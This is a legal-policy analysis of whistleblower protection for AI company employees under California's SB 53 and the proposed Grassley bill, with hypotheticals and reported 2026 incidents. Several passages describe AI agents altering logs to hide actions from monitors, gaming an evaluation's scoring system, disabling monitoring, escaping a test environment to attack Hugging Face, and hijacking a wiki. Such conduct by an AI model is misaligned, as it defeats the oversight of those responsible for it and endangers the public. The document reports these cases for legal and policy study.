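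She might do better to change her prediction and report, before the attacks happen, the foreseeable risk that any one of the forty will kill more than 50 people. Someone with expert help to make poison gas might, for example, release it in a crowded station. Harms that are small by nature are harder to bring within the definition. If an unsupervised agent extorted money from people one at a time and drove hundreds of them to suicide, the legislature's wording would probably exclude the deaths, however many there were.

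The Grassley bill does not require the harm to come from a single incident. After the first few attacks, the employee could name people who had been killed, which would make the danger specific. If the company had heard about the attacks and left the model as it was, she could also report a failure to respond. The bill would probably protect her, and this is one of the safer predictions about it.

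### A cyberattack that a human directs

Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to shut down hospitals across several states. The gang chooses the hospitals and reviews each stage, while the model finds the security flaws and writes the code to exploit them. SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Because the gang closely supervises the model, an employee who foresees the attack cannot rely on this part of the definition, even if hundreds of patients may die.

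The legislature's findings help her somewhat, because they refer to catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions, including artificial intelligence-enabled hacking". Hackers who use AI maliciously usually give it instructions, so it seems odd that legislators would name this danger and then exclude most examples of it. But a general statement of purpose rarely overrides a specific limit in the same act, and some malicious users leave a model to work alone.

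Her most inventive argument would use the category for models that evade "the control of its frontier developer or user". If the developer trained the model to refuse hacking requests and the gang tricked it into helping, the model has arguably evaded its developer's control while obeying its user. The word "or" supports this reading. But a court would probably reject the argument. It seems more accurate to say that the gang evaded the developer's control, and the argument would make the limit on cyberattacks almost pointless, since nearly every criminal use of a model breaks its developer's rules.

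The result is hard to defend as a judgment about danger. SB 53's weapons category has no rule about supervision, so a model's expert help with a nerve gas attack counts even if a terrorist directs every step. The harm to a hospital patient is the same whether the model or the gang was in charge. The supervision limit makes more sense as a way to spare companies from reporting on every crime their customers might commit, but giving employees a right to send a warning would not have imposed that burden.

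The U.S. Senate text of the Grassley bill covers any federal violation committed during the "use" of artificial intelligence, whether or not the employer is the offender. Hacking hospitals is a federal crime, so an employee who had seen the gang's activity in the company's records could report it even if her company was responding well. If she had seen only that the model would be useful to such a gang, she would have to show that the company had failed to respond appropriately to the danger.

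### Poorly guarded model weights

An engineer finds copies of a new model's weights on a server that half the company can access, but she has no evidence that anyone has taken them. The Grassley bill protects her more clearly here than in the other cases, because she can report a security vulnerability without showing a theft, a danger to the public or a failure to respond.

LawAI reads the bill as covering weaknesses that expose "algorithmic secrets" as well as weights, but the coverage of algorithmic secrets is less certain. The weights are the model in a usable form, so they fit the bill's reference to an "artificial system". A document explaining a new training method may not fit, because a thief would still have to build the system. The engineer could reply that the method lets the thief acquire the technology "by theft or other means".

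SB 53 mentions a developer's "storage" of a model, so careless storage can create a catastrophic risk. But the engineer must explain how the stolen model could cause harm. This is fairly easy if the model can help make a nerve agent, because a thief who has the weights can often remove the safeguards, then use the model or sell it to someone who will. If the model's worst ability is writing convincing advertisements, there may be no way for the theft to cause 50 casualties.

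She might argue that the weights themselves are property worth over $1 billion. SB 53's rules for companies define property as "tangible or intangible", which may well include weights, although the Labor Code chapter doesn't repeat the definition. The argument would probably fail if the thief is human, because the loss must come from the model doing one of the listed things. It would be stronger if the model copied itself to an outside server, since the model would then be evading control. Even then, she would have to show a danger to health or safety as well as the financial loss.

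A broken promise would again be easier to report. The California Legislature's text requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized transfer, including by its own staff. This presumably covers models that customers can use online but cannot download. If the framework limits access to a small team and the engineer finds that half the company has access, she can report a violation. That would be harder if the framework promised only "industry-standard security", because she and her employer could argue for a long time about what the standard is.

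### Deception at work and deception in a test

Suppose a model writing software for its developer alters its own activity log to hide what it is doing from a monitoring program, and nobody is testing it for deception. SB 53 makes this a critical safety incident if the behavior demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The company would then have 15 days to report it, and an employee could report the company if it did not. SB 53 is an exception here. In general, according to Merken and Scarcella, no broad US law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm.

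The company and the employee would probably disagree about how much the altered log proves. The company might say that the model was only hiding a shortcut it took to finish its task sooner. The employee could answer that the reason hardly matters, because a model that can hide trivial actions from the monitoring program can also hide very harmful ones. Her answer is persuasive, but "materially" requires a judgment about size, and one altered log may not be enough.

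If the same model does the same thing in a test designed to elicit deception, the company has no critical safety incident to report. A covered employee may still report the behavior, because the Labor Code text on FindLaw excludes tests only from the definition of an incident, not from the definition of catastrophic risk. She may use the test result as evidence that the model could evade control and kill people, but she would still have to connect the result to harm on the required scale.

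This difference makes sense because companies might run fewer tests if they had to report every deceptive act they deliberately provoked. But a test would be useless if nobody could rely on its results. If a large developer released a model and left an alarming result out of the risk summary it must publish, an employee could report the omission as a violation.

The Hugging Face incident falls between these two examples. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, recounts that the agents tried to trick the evaluation's scoring system, including by tampering with logs. The evaluation was designed to measure hacking. The act excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" most naturally means deception that undermines the developer's controls. On that reading, the exclusion would not apply. OpenAI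 could respond that tricking a scoring system is cheating on a test rather than subverting a control, but that argument is weaker for the log tampering.

The Grassley bill doesn't distinguish between a model's behavior in tests and in ordinary work. An employee would have to show that there was a substantial and specific danger and that the company responded poorly to it. Deception during ordinary work would usually be better evidence, because a lawyer could argue that a contrived test shows only what a model does in strange circumstances. If the company had studied the deception and cut off the model's access to sensitive systems, the employee might have nothing to report under the bill, even if the deception occurred during ordinary work.

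### A researcher who objects to the whole race

The last employee believes companies are reckless to race to build AI that can improve itself. She thinks such a system will eventually escape human control and kill a vast number of people. But she can't name a failed test, a broken promise or a defect in any particular model.

Her belief fits SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk well. She fears that a model will evade control and kill more than 50 people in one incident, and the definition doesn't require her to identify a defect. She can also cite the legislature's finding in the act that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including loss of control, unless companies develop it carefully. That finding would make it awkward for a court to call her fear baseless.

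She still has two problems. Section 1107.1, on FindLaw, protects reports that "the frontier developer's activities" pose the danger, while her complaint is about an industry. She could say that her employer is contributing to the race, but she would then have to explain what it is doing. The larger problem is that the danger must be "specific". The Federal Circuit quotes the Merit Systems Protection Board's rule against protecting reports of a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" that involves no particular person, place or thing. The harm she fears is far from negligible, but it is ill-defined unless she gives particulars.

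Her employer might also say that she merely disagrees with its strategy. *Turner v. Good* explains that a federal employee who complains about a lawful policy decision must reasonably believe that it reveals a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger. The Grassley bill has no separate rule about policy disagreements. Even for federal employees, the Federal Circuit holds that a safety warning does not lose protection just because it concerns policy. The researcher may therefore object to the strategy, but she needs to identify a danger that follows from it.

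Expertise alone would not make up for the lack of specifics. In Teresa Chambers's case, the judges treated her long experience in public safety as a reason to find her belief reasonable, but she had also named a road and said that fewer officers were patrolling it. A distinguished AI researcher may reasonably believe that the AI race will end badly and still be unable to name anything specific for an investigator to examine.

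The employee might be able to protect herself by adding one concrete warning to her general criticism. Chambers's agency brought a single charge over a passage that contained both her statement about the road and broad remarks about her force. The court found the statement about the road protected and threw out the whole charge. That rule concerns how federal agencies discipline their staff, so a private company would not have to follow it. But if the concrete warning had contributed to the employee's dismissal, SB 53 would help her in a similar way by requiring the company to show that it would have fired her anyway. Without such a warning, she would very probably lose under both measures.

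The table gives the likeliest result in each case for a covered employee with reasonable grounds for her belief.

| What she reports | SB 53 | Grassley bill | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model may escape a cyber evaluation | Doubtful as a catastrophic risk; protected if the company broke its framework | Probably protected if the company ignored warning signs | Open, especially on whether the public was in danger |
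| 49 deaths or 51 | 51 passes the threshold; 49 fails unless injuries or uncertainty could raise the total above 50 | Same treatment for both; needs a failure to respond | Clear on the number; less clear for estimates |
| A 2% chance of 1,000 deaths | Large enough, but perhaps not "specific" | Perhaps not "specific"; needs a failure to respond | Open |
| Hundreds of deaths in separate incidents | Probably unprotected, unless one act by the model caused them or one attack could kill over 50 | Probably protected if the company failed to respond | Fairly settled by the wording |
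| A large cyberattack that a human directs | Probably unprotected | Protected as a report of a federal crime, or of a failure to respond | Fairly settled, unless the human does very little |
| Poorly guarded weights | Protected if theft could lead to a catastrophe or the company broke its framework | Protected for state-of-the-art models | Clear under the bill; depends on the facts under SB 53 |
| Deception during ordinary work | Protected as a catastrophic risk, or if the company hides a qualifying incident | Protected if the company failed to respond to a specific danger | Open on how much risk the deception shows |
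| Deception in a test designed to elicit it | No incident, but usable as evidence of a catastrophic risk | Same rule as for ordinary work, with weaker evidence | Clear that it is no incident; open on its weight as evidence |
| The whole race is reckless | Very probably unprotected | Very probably unprotected | Fairly settled, if courts follow the federal cases |

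## What has happened to warnings in practice

By the start of December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. In that time, employees of AI companies emailed their executives about their concerns, resigned publicly, signed an open letter and talked to reporters. There is no public evidence that any of them warned California's Attorney General or a federal authority under the act, and no publicly known lawsuit relies on the act's ban on retaliation.

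Someone may still have used the act. Reports to the Attorney General are largely confidential, so a safety tester could have made one and kept her job without the public finding out. The Attorney General's first annual summary of these reports is not due until 2027, so there is no published count yet. In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the things California needed to do.

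### The dismissal of a safety executive

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026, around the time SB 53 took effect. She had criticized a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had also raised concerns about child safety, and that the company fired her within weeks of her objections. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

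She is not publicly known to have complained to a regulator or used any other statutory channel outside the company. SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because sexual content in a chatbot does not pose a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's general whistleblower statute might have covered her objections if she had reasonably believed that the launch would break a law, such as one protecting children.

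Sayidali and colleagues say that almost nobody could prove Beiermeister's firing was retaliation. That is true of an outsider reading the news, but if a protected report had contributed to her dismissal, SB 53 and the Grassley bill would require OpenAI to prove that it would have fired her for discrimination alone. Her larger difficulty would be showing that she had made a protected report, because objecting to a product that may be lawful often does not count as one.

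### Emails about weak monitoring

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures. The New York Times, whose reporters saw some of the messages, published this account on September 29 in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognized "a need to move faster".

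SB 53 also covers reports to superiors, so the emails could have been protected disclosures. The two would have had to be covered employees with reasonable cause to believe that the poor monitoring created a catastrophic risk or broke one of the act's rules. The New York Times does not report that OpenAI punished them, so nobody has had to decide whether the act protected them.

Executives had not given the employees an answer that took the problem seriously, and a ban on retaliation could not make them give one. The anonymous internal process that SB 53 requires, which exists for complaints that managers would rather not pass on, might have done slightly more. If the employees had used it, OpenAI would have had to send them monthly updates, and the company's directors would have received the complaint within about three months. An ordinary email to an executive does not trigger either duty.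 There is no public evidence that the employees used the process.

The employees' judgment looks good in retrospect. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as Axios reported. OpenAI was referring to signs in its models' behavior rather than to the emails, but both point to weak monitoring. Still, newspapers rarely write about warnings that turn out to be wrong. OpenAI's executives may have received dozens of other warnings that year and been right to reject most of them. Outsiders don't know, so they can conclude from the two emails that good warnings sometimes fail, but not how often warnings are good.

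Unnamed OpenAI employees also talked to Reuters about an earlier incident, in which a swarm of the company's agents took over a German wiki site. The employees had known about it for weeks. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. SB 53 does not explicitly protect disclosures to the press, but an official channel probably would not have made the incident public. Hijacking a wiki hurts nobody physically, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it to the state, and the state has no general duty to publish the individual reports it receives.

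### Warnings addressed to the public

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They acknowledged that their companies were under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, meaning using AI to build better AI. The 2024 "right to warn" letter had thirteen signatories, six of them anonymous. The size of the 2026 group gave its members some protection that no statute had provided, because a company that can quietly push out one critic would struggle to push out hundreds of its staff.

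The signatories were calling for a change in policy and did not use a statutory channel. An employee who gave the Attorney General the same text would probably not be making a protected disclosure under SB 53, because the text describes pressure on the whole industry instead of a specific danger from her employer's activities. Large groups can also disclose less than individuals. Few of the signatories could have known the same confidential test result, and those who did could not have published it without breaching their contracts.

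In September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination between the companies. The plaintiffs did not sue the employees who signed it, but company lawyers now have a defensible reason to discourage staff from joining rivals' employees in a public warning. An employee would find it hard to tell whether the lawyers were worried about antitrust law or about the criticism.

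Jacob Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In early September he announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the post went viral. Soon afterwards Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed.

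Coxon posted on X, which is not a statutory channel, and there is no public evidence that he also used one. If Anthropic had punished him for the post, he would have had trouble qualifying for protection under SB 53, because he may not have been a covered employee, he was speaking to the public, and his complaint was about a race between companies. Yet his resignation drew far more attention than a confidential report to California officials would have.

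It is less clear how much the resignation changed. Anthropic disclosed another break-in by one of its models the day after Coxon's post, and the Hugging Face incident had already alarmed politicians, so Amodei might have published the same essay anyway. There is better evidence that such warnings reached state officials. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate large AI models. They cited both the recent incidents and "warnings from insiders".

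### A retaliation claim under the older law

The clearest public claim that an AI company fired someone for a safety warning concerns events before SB 53. Devin Kim, an early engineer at xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court on June 9, 2026, according to *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* (Berg, 2026). He says his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to company leaders on AI safety.

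Kim says he had complained repeatedly about the lack of safeguards on Grok, xAI's chatbot. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports his allegation that Ba dismissed such worries by saying "AI will kill us all anyway". Kim is seeking compensatory and punitive damages, and a declaration that the companies broke California's whistleblower laws. Neither company had commented on the allegations when the suit became public.

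The wording of Kim's complaint reflects the limits of the older law. His lawyers say he warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. Their examples range from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. An engineer worried about weapons would more naturally say that people might die, but his lawyers had good reason to describe the danger as future lawbreaking because California's general statute protects reports of illegality.

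Discrimination may be the more useful example in court, because several laws forbid it. Kim also alleges that Ba tried to avoid a legally required audit in the European Union by misrepresenting a model's metrics. This sounds like his most concrete accusation of lawbreaking, but it may help him less than it appears, because section 1102.5 covers violations of federal, state and local rules and does not mention foreign ones.

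If xAI had fired Kim a year later, he could also have tried to use SB 53. A chatbot that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction fits the act's definition of catastrophic risk, and he had complained to his supervisor, whom the act lists as a recipient. But he led work on research tools, so xAI could have argued that he wasn't responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A judge would then have had to choose between the broad and narrow readings of "covered employee", which no court has yet done.

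### The Attorney General's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The lawsuit is the most important action by the official SB 53 names to receive employees' warnings, but he did not base it directly on that law. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing. He also claims that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community.

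Lawyers can use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce other statutes, so SB 53 may still become part of the case, though news accounts of the complaint do not mention it. Bonta may have preferred the older laws because neither requires him to show a risk of more than 50 casualties. Their penalty is smaller, at $2,500 per violation compared with up to $1 million under SB 53, but he also wants a judge to change how OpenAI operates and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct.

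The suit weakens LawAI's objection that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law. Bonta claims that unsafe testing is itself a public nuisance. If the court agrees, he could act on an employee's warning about a dangerous test even if her company had kept every promise in its safety framework. No court has ruled on the claim, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

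Much of the publicly described evidence came from OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also cited OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company had disabled monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An employee may have helped the investigators in confidence, but there is no public evidence of it. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of telling the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, so the two employees' emails would be valuable to him.

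Bonta has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. His office said that the attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" and that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit makes it safer for OpenAI's employees to come forward. Section 1102.5 protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law. If a programmer who is not a covered employee has evidence that OpenAI misled the public about its tests, she could now show much more easily that her belief was reasonable, because the state's chief law enforcement officer considers such conduct illegal. A contractor with the same evidence would still have to show that she was legally an employee.

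### How whistleblowers fared in finance

AI whistleblower law is too new to measure how well it works, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a useful comparison. It protects employees of public companies who report fraud, and many people expected it to greatly improve their protection against retaliation. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined all of the more than 700 decisions that the US Department of Labor made on retaliation claims in the act's first three years. Employees won only 3.6 percent of cases at the first stage, an OSHA investigation, and 6.5 percent of those that went on to a hearing before an administrative judge.

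Moberly found that officials had read the law's protections narrowly and sometimes applied them wrongly, to employees' disadvantage. His figures do not show how many of the losing employees deserved to win. Some presumably had weak claims, and employers may have settled some of the strong ones before a decision. But the low win rates suggest that a statute that looks generous can do little for most of the people who invoke it.

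This is especially worrying for supporters of the Grassley bill, which would adopt the same airline procedure and burden of proof as Sarbanes-Oxley and also start claims at the Department of Labor. Officials there would have to decide whether a company had failed to respond "appropriately" to a danger from AI, a harder question than most in accounting fraud cases. SB 53 is less comparable, because California employees can go straight to a state court. Even so, every limit in SB 53 gives an employer another way to win before a judge considers why it fired someone. A company can dispute whether it is a frontier developer, whether the employee was covered, and whether she had reason to fear a single incident with more than 50 casualties.

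*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines who brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17 percent, journalists for 13 percent, auditors for 10 percent and the SEC for 7 percent. These figures support the idea behind whistleblower laws that insiders notice things official watchdogs miss. They also suggest that a law that protects reports to the government but not to the press leaves out one of the more productive routes for exposing fraud.

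In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, the person said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost significant responsibilities. AI researchers have also described fears about their careers. Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead its work on AI ethics, after she protested a colleague's dismissal. The San Francisco Public Press quotes her as saying she was "terrified" that she would never work in technology again.

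Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under a federal law on fraud against the government, a whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Employees in health care can often use this law because their companies do a lot of business with the government. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in industries where such rewards were rarely available. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

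Neither SB 53 nor the Grassley bill offers whistleblowers a reward, and it would be hard to design one for AI. In a fraud case, the government can recover money and share it with the whistleblower. If an engineer's warning stops a company from releasing a model that could help make a nerve agent, there is no money to recover. Legislators could give her part of a penalty, but only if the company had broken a law.

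The study also covers only frauds that somebody eventually exposed, so it does not measure how many stayed hidden. An investigator can usually establish from a company's accounts whether a fraud took place, but nobody can check in the same way whether a model would have caused a disaster that never happened. The findings therefore apply best to AI employees who report false statements or skipped tests, and least to those who predict a catastrophe.

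### How a nuclear regulator handles warnings

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the country's reactors, runs a program for allegations, its term for unverified claims of a safety problem or wrongdoing. Workers, contractors and members of the public can submit them, and the commission has typically received hundreds a year. A board of its staff reviews each one and decides what to do, which may mean sending inspectors, demanding an explanation from the plant or opening an investigation. The commission then tells the person who submitted the allegation what it found.

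The commission can do this because it has its own detailed safety rules and engineers who can apply them. If a worker reports that a cooling pump is failing its tests, an inspector can look up how much water the pump must deliver, measure the flow and order repairs. The worker doesn't have to estimate how many people a meltdown would kill. The commission can also fine the plant for retaliating against the worker, who can separately claim lost wages through the Department of Labor.

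An OpenAI employee who reported poor monitoring in the spring of 2026 had no equivalent place to take her warning. California's Attorney General could have compared the company's conduct with its published framework, but the state had set no standard for how closely a developer must monitor its models during a test. An official who received the warning would have had to work out what counts as adequate monitoring before judging OpenAI's.

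Regulators do not always enforce the standards they have. In the 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the company that ran the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, objected that the plant was moving hot fuel into a storage pool in a way its license did not allow. Pooley (1996), in *Nuclear Warriors*, a cover story for Time, described how his managers resisted him and how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had known about the practice for years without stopping it. After the story appeared, the commission kept Millstone's reactors shut for more than two years, and the operator later faced a $2.1 million fine.

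Like the OpenAI employees who spoke to reporters, Galatis needed publicity. But he could show that the plant was breaking a rule the commission had already approved, so once people were paying attention, regulators could order the company to change without first settling how likely an accident was. We cannot tell from the nuclear program how well the same approach would work for AI, because engineers understand cooling pumps far better than anyone understands how a new model will behave, and a regulator would first have to decide what to measure.

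## Can protecting the speaker replace defining the danger?

A nuclear inspector who receives a warning has rules to check it against. Nobody has written equally detailed rules for AI, and agreeing on them could take years. A legislature might therefore protect the engineers who give warnings and leave the danger undefined. Whether that would be enough depends on what the legislature wants to achieve by legally recognizing the danger.

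### Four meanings of "recognition"

A law can recognize catastrophic AI risk in any of four senses:

- The statute names the danger.
- An employee may report it safely.
- An authority must assess the report.
- A company must reduce the danger.

When a tester finds that a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent, what happens next depends on what the statute requires. If it only names the danger, her company can still fire her for complaining. If it protects her when she reports the danger, she keeps her job, but the official who receives her report may not read it. If he has to assess the report, he may agree with her and still have no power to stop the release. The company has to do something about the model only if the statute imposes a duty to reduce the danger.

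Legislatures can provide any one of these without the others. New York's RAISE Act refers to catastrophic risk but has no special protection for employees who report it, while the state's section 740 protects employees who warn of danger but does not mention AI. The table compares the two main AI measures with the regulation of nuclear plants.

| | Names the danger | Employee may report it safely | Authority must assess the report | Company must reduce the danger |
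|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, with thresholds for casualties and damage | Yes, if she is a covered employee | Only if it is a developer's own incident report | Only as far as its published framework promises |
| Grassley bill | Only as a "substantial and specific danger" | Yes, if someone failed to respond to it | No | No |
| Nuclear regulation | Yes, in detailed safety rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |

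California's legislators knew that *SB 53* (2025) stopped short of a general duty to reduce danger. In its opening findings, they wrote that they wanted more transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", which the act does not require as such.

In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch argue that this leaves too much to employees. They say a company does not have to report the details of a new risk from a released model, or act on it, until someone has been harmed, so the moral burden of warning the state falls on its staff. They slightly overstate this, because a large developer must take any precautions its framework promises and must report some kinds of deception by a model before anyone is harmed. But they are right that if the framework promises little, the state may hear about the risk only from an employee.

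### The case for protecting the speaker first

The argument for protecting speakers instead of defining the danger has four premises. This is a reconstruction, because different supporters of whistleblower laws rely on different parts of the argument.

1. Legislators cannot list the dangers of a new technology in advance.
2. Employees of AI companies will see those dangers first.
3. If the law protects them under an open standard, court cases will gradually give the standard a meaning.
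4. Legislators who disagree about the danger can still agree to protect the people who report it.

#### Listing dangers in advance

California's legislators foresaw more than the argument implies they could. They listed cyberattacks among the harms in SB 1047 in 2024, and models that evade control among the risks in SB 53 in 2025. Both bills came before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked another company.

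The legislators were less accurate in predicting how severe the first serious cases would be. They had required companies to report a loss of control only if it killed or injured someone, and the agents physically hurt nobody. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of regulation wanted a lower reporting threshold after the attacks. Governor Newsom told state agencies to recommend ways to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

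So legislators can apparently name the main kinds of danger, but not the form each will first take. This is a good reason to leave a definition partly open, for example by ending its list with "or comparable harm", but a much weaker reason to have no list.

#### Seeing the danger first

The Senate Judiciary Committee supported the early version of SB 53, arguing that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate AI models without information from insiders. It called whistleblowers "the last line of defense" when a company puts growth ahead of public welfare. The two OpenAI employees who complained of weak monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack fit this description.

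Insiders know things the public does not. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators. If that is accurate, people at the company knew of more than fifty that outsiders did not.

But insiders do not always see a danger first. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* recounts OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face, the victim, told it days after the attack. The employees had noticed the weakness but not the break-in. Insiders may also find it harder to monitor models in future. The Associated Press reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's finding that models become harder to supervise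 as they become more capable.

Questioning companies directly may be an alternative to relying on whistleblowers. As far as anyone knows, that is how investigators got the figure of 80 incidents, and no employee had to risk her job. An authority with the power to demand answers can learn much of what insiders know, but it needs a reason to ask. In this case the reason was an attack that had already happened. An employee's warning could have given investigators a reason to ask earlier.

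#### Letting cases supply the meaning

Courts eventually gave "substantial and specific danger" a fairly clear meaning for federal employees. But the Federal Circuit's second *Chambers* decision came more than thirty years after Congress adopted the phrase, while a frontier AI model may be obsolete within a year or two.

AI cases could also be rare. In its first eleven months, SB 53's ban on retaliation produced no publicly known lawsuit. An employer may settle a claim or, where the law allows, send it to private arbitration, and neither sets a precedent for later employees. The Attorney General's annual summary of employees' reports will not help them much either, because the act requires him to anonymize and aggregate the information. An engineer may learn from it that nine people reported a catastrophic risk last year, but probably not whether any of them had evidence like hers.

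He could partly solve this problem by publishing guidance with hypothetical examples. The guidance would not bind a court, but an engineer could read it before she spoke. A court can tell her whether she was protected only after she has lost her job.

#### Agreeing on protection

Protecting whistleblowers attracts broad support. The early version of SB 53, which consisted mainly of whistleblower protections, met almost no resistance. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy could still vote for such a bill, since it would burden companies very little if no catastrophe was coming.

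This kind of agreement can be shallow. The Grassley bill has had sponsors from both parties since May 2025, but Congress still has not passed it. Legislators may agree that employees should be able to report a danger without agreeing on which dangers count. They have to settle on some wording to finish a bill, so disagreement about the danger tends to become disagreement about the wording, as when business groups objected to the phrase "specific and substantial danger" in SB 53.

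### A protected report needs a subject

An employment law that protected reports on any subject would also protect trivial complaints. Legislators who want to protect warnings must therefore describe the warnings they mean, even if only vaguely. "Substantial and specific danger" is also a definition, although judges have to decide what it covers. An open standard mainly changes who defines the danger and when. A legislature that sets a threshold does most of the defining before an engineer speaks, while under an open standard a judge may do it years after her employer has fired her.

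The closest substitute for defining the danger would be to protect reports according to who receives them. A statute could protect any honest, confidential report to the Attorney General about an AI company's work, whatever danger it described. The expert group that Newsom convened before SB 53 had a partly similar idea. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes its suggestion that legislators might draw on "good faith" reporting of risks in fields such as cybersecurity.

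Under a rule like this, the tester with the nerve agent results would not have to count possible victims or wonder whether the harm would come from a single incident. The rule is practical because a mistaken report to one government office does limited damage. But it would only make reporting safe, and the official who opened her letter would still need some idea of which dangers the state wanted to prevent.

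#### Open standards and fixed thresholds

People who prefer an open standard worry most that employees will keep quiet. LawAI raises this objection to California's threshold, and Luskin adds that companies look for qualifications in whistleblower laws and interpret them as narrowly as they can. She points out that the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects people who report financial misconduct, sets no minimum loss for protection from retaliation.

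Luskin also criticizes SB 53's exclusion of lawful federal activity, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but killed people and badly damaged others' health. An exclusion that seems sensible when legislators write it can leave out dangers that people later wish someone had reported.

The argument for a fixed line is that it makes a research laboratory easier to manage. The business groups told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that "a brightline threshold is needed". A manager who wants to discipline an employee for poor work needs to know whether the objections she raised last month were protected. A clear line lets him find out in advance and reduces the number of complaints the state receives about ordinary scientific disputes. The groups wanted the line drawn at illegal conduct, but the same reasoning could support drawing it at a number of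 casualties.

A casualty figure works as a legal threshold only if people can tell which side of it they are on. Drivers can check a speedometer to see whether they are over the speed limit, but no instrument measures how many people a model might kill. SB 53's figure of more than 50 casualties is therefore clear when the state asks whether a company should have reported a disaster that has already happened, but much less clear when an engineer has to predict one.

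Vague wording can silence employees too. An engineer who reads "substantial and specific danger" may not know whether a judge would think a 2 percent chance of disaster qualifies, and a cautious lawyer might tell her to say nothing. Legislators could reduce both problems by listing some dangers that always qualify, such as expert-level help with a nerve agent, and protecting reports of other substantial dangers under an open standard. The tester with the nerve agent results would then know that she was protected, and an engineer who reported a danger nobody had thought of could still argue that she was.

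#### Leaks and false alarms

Some critics worry more about the security of the information than about how the law defines danger. The business groups objected to making companies send regular risk summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, warning that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal them. Theft would leave the public less safe than if the summaries had never been written. The concern applies equally to an employee's report, which might contain the model's instructions for making a weapon.

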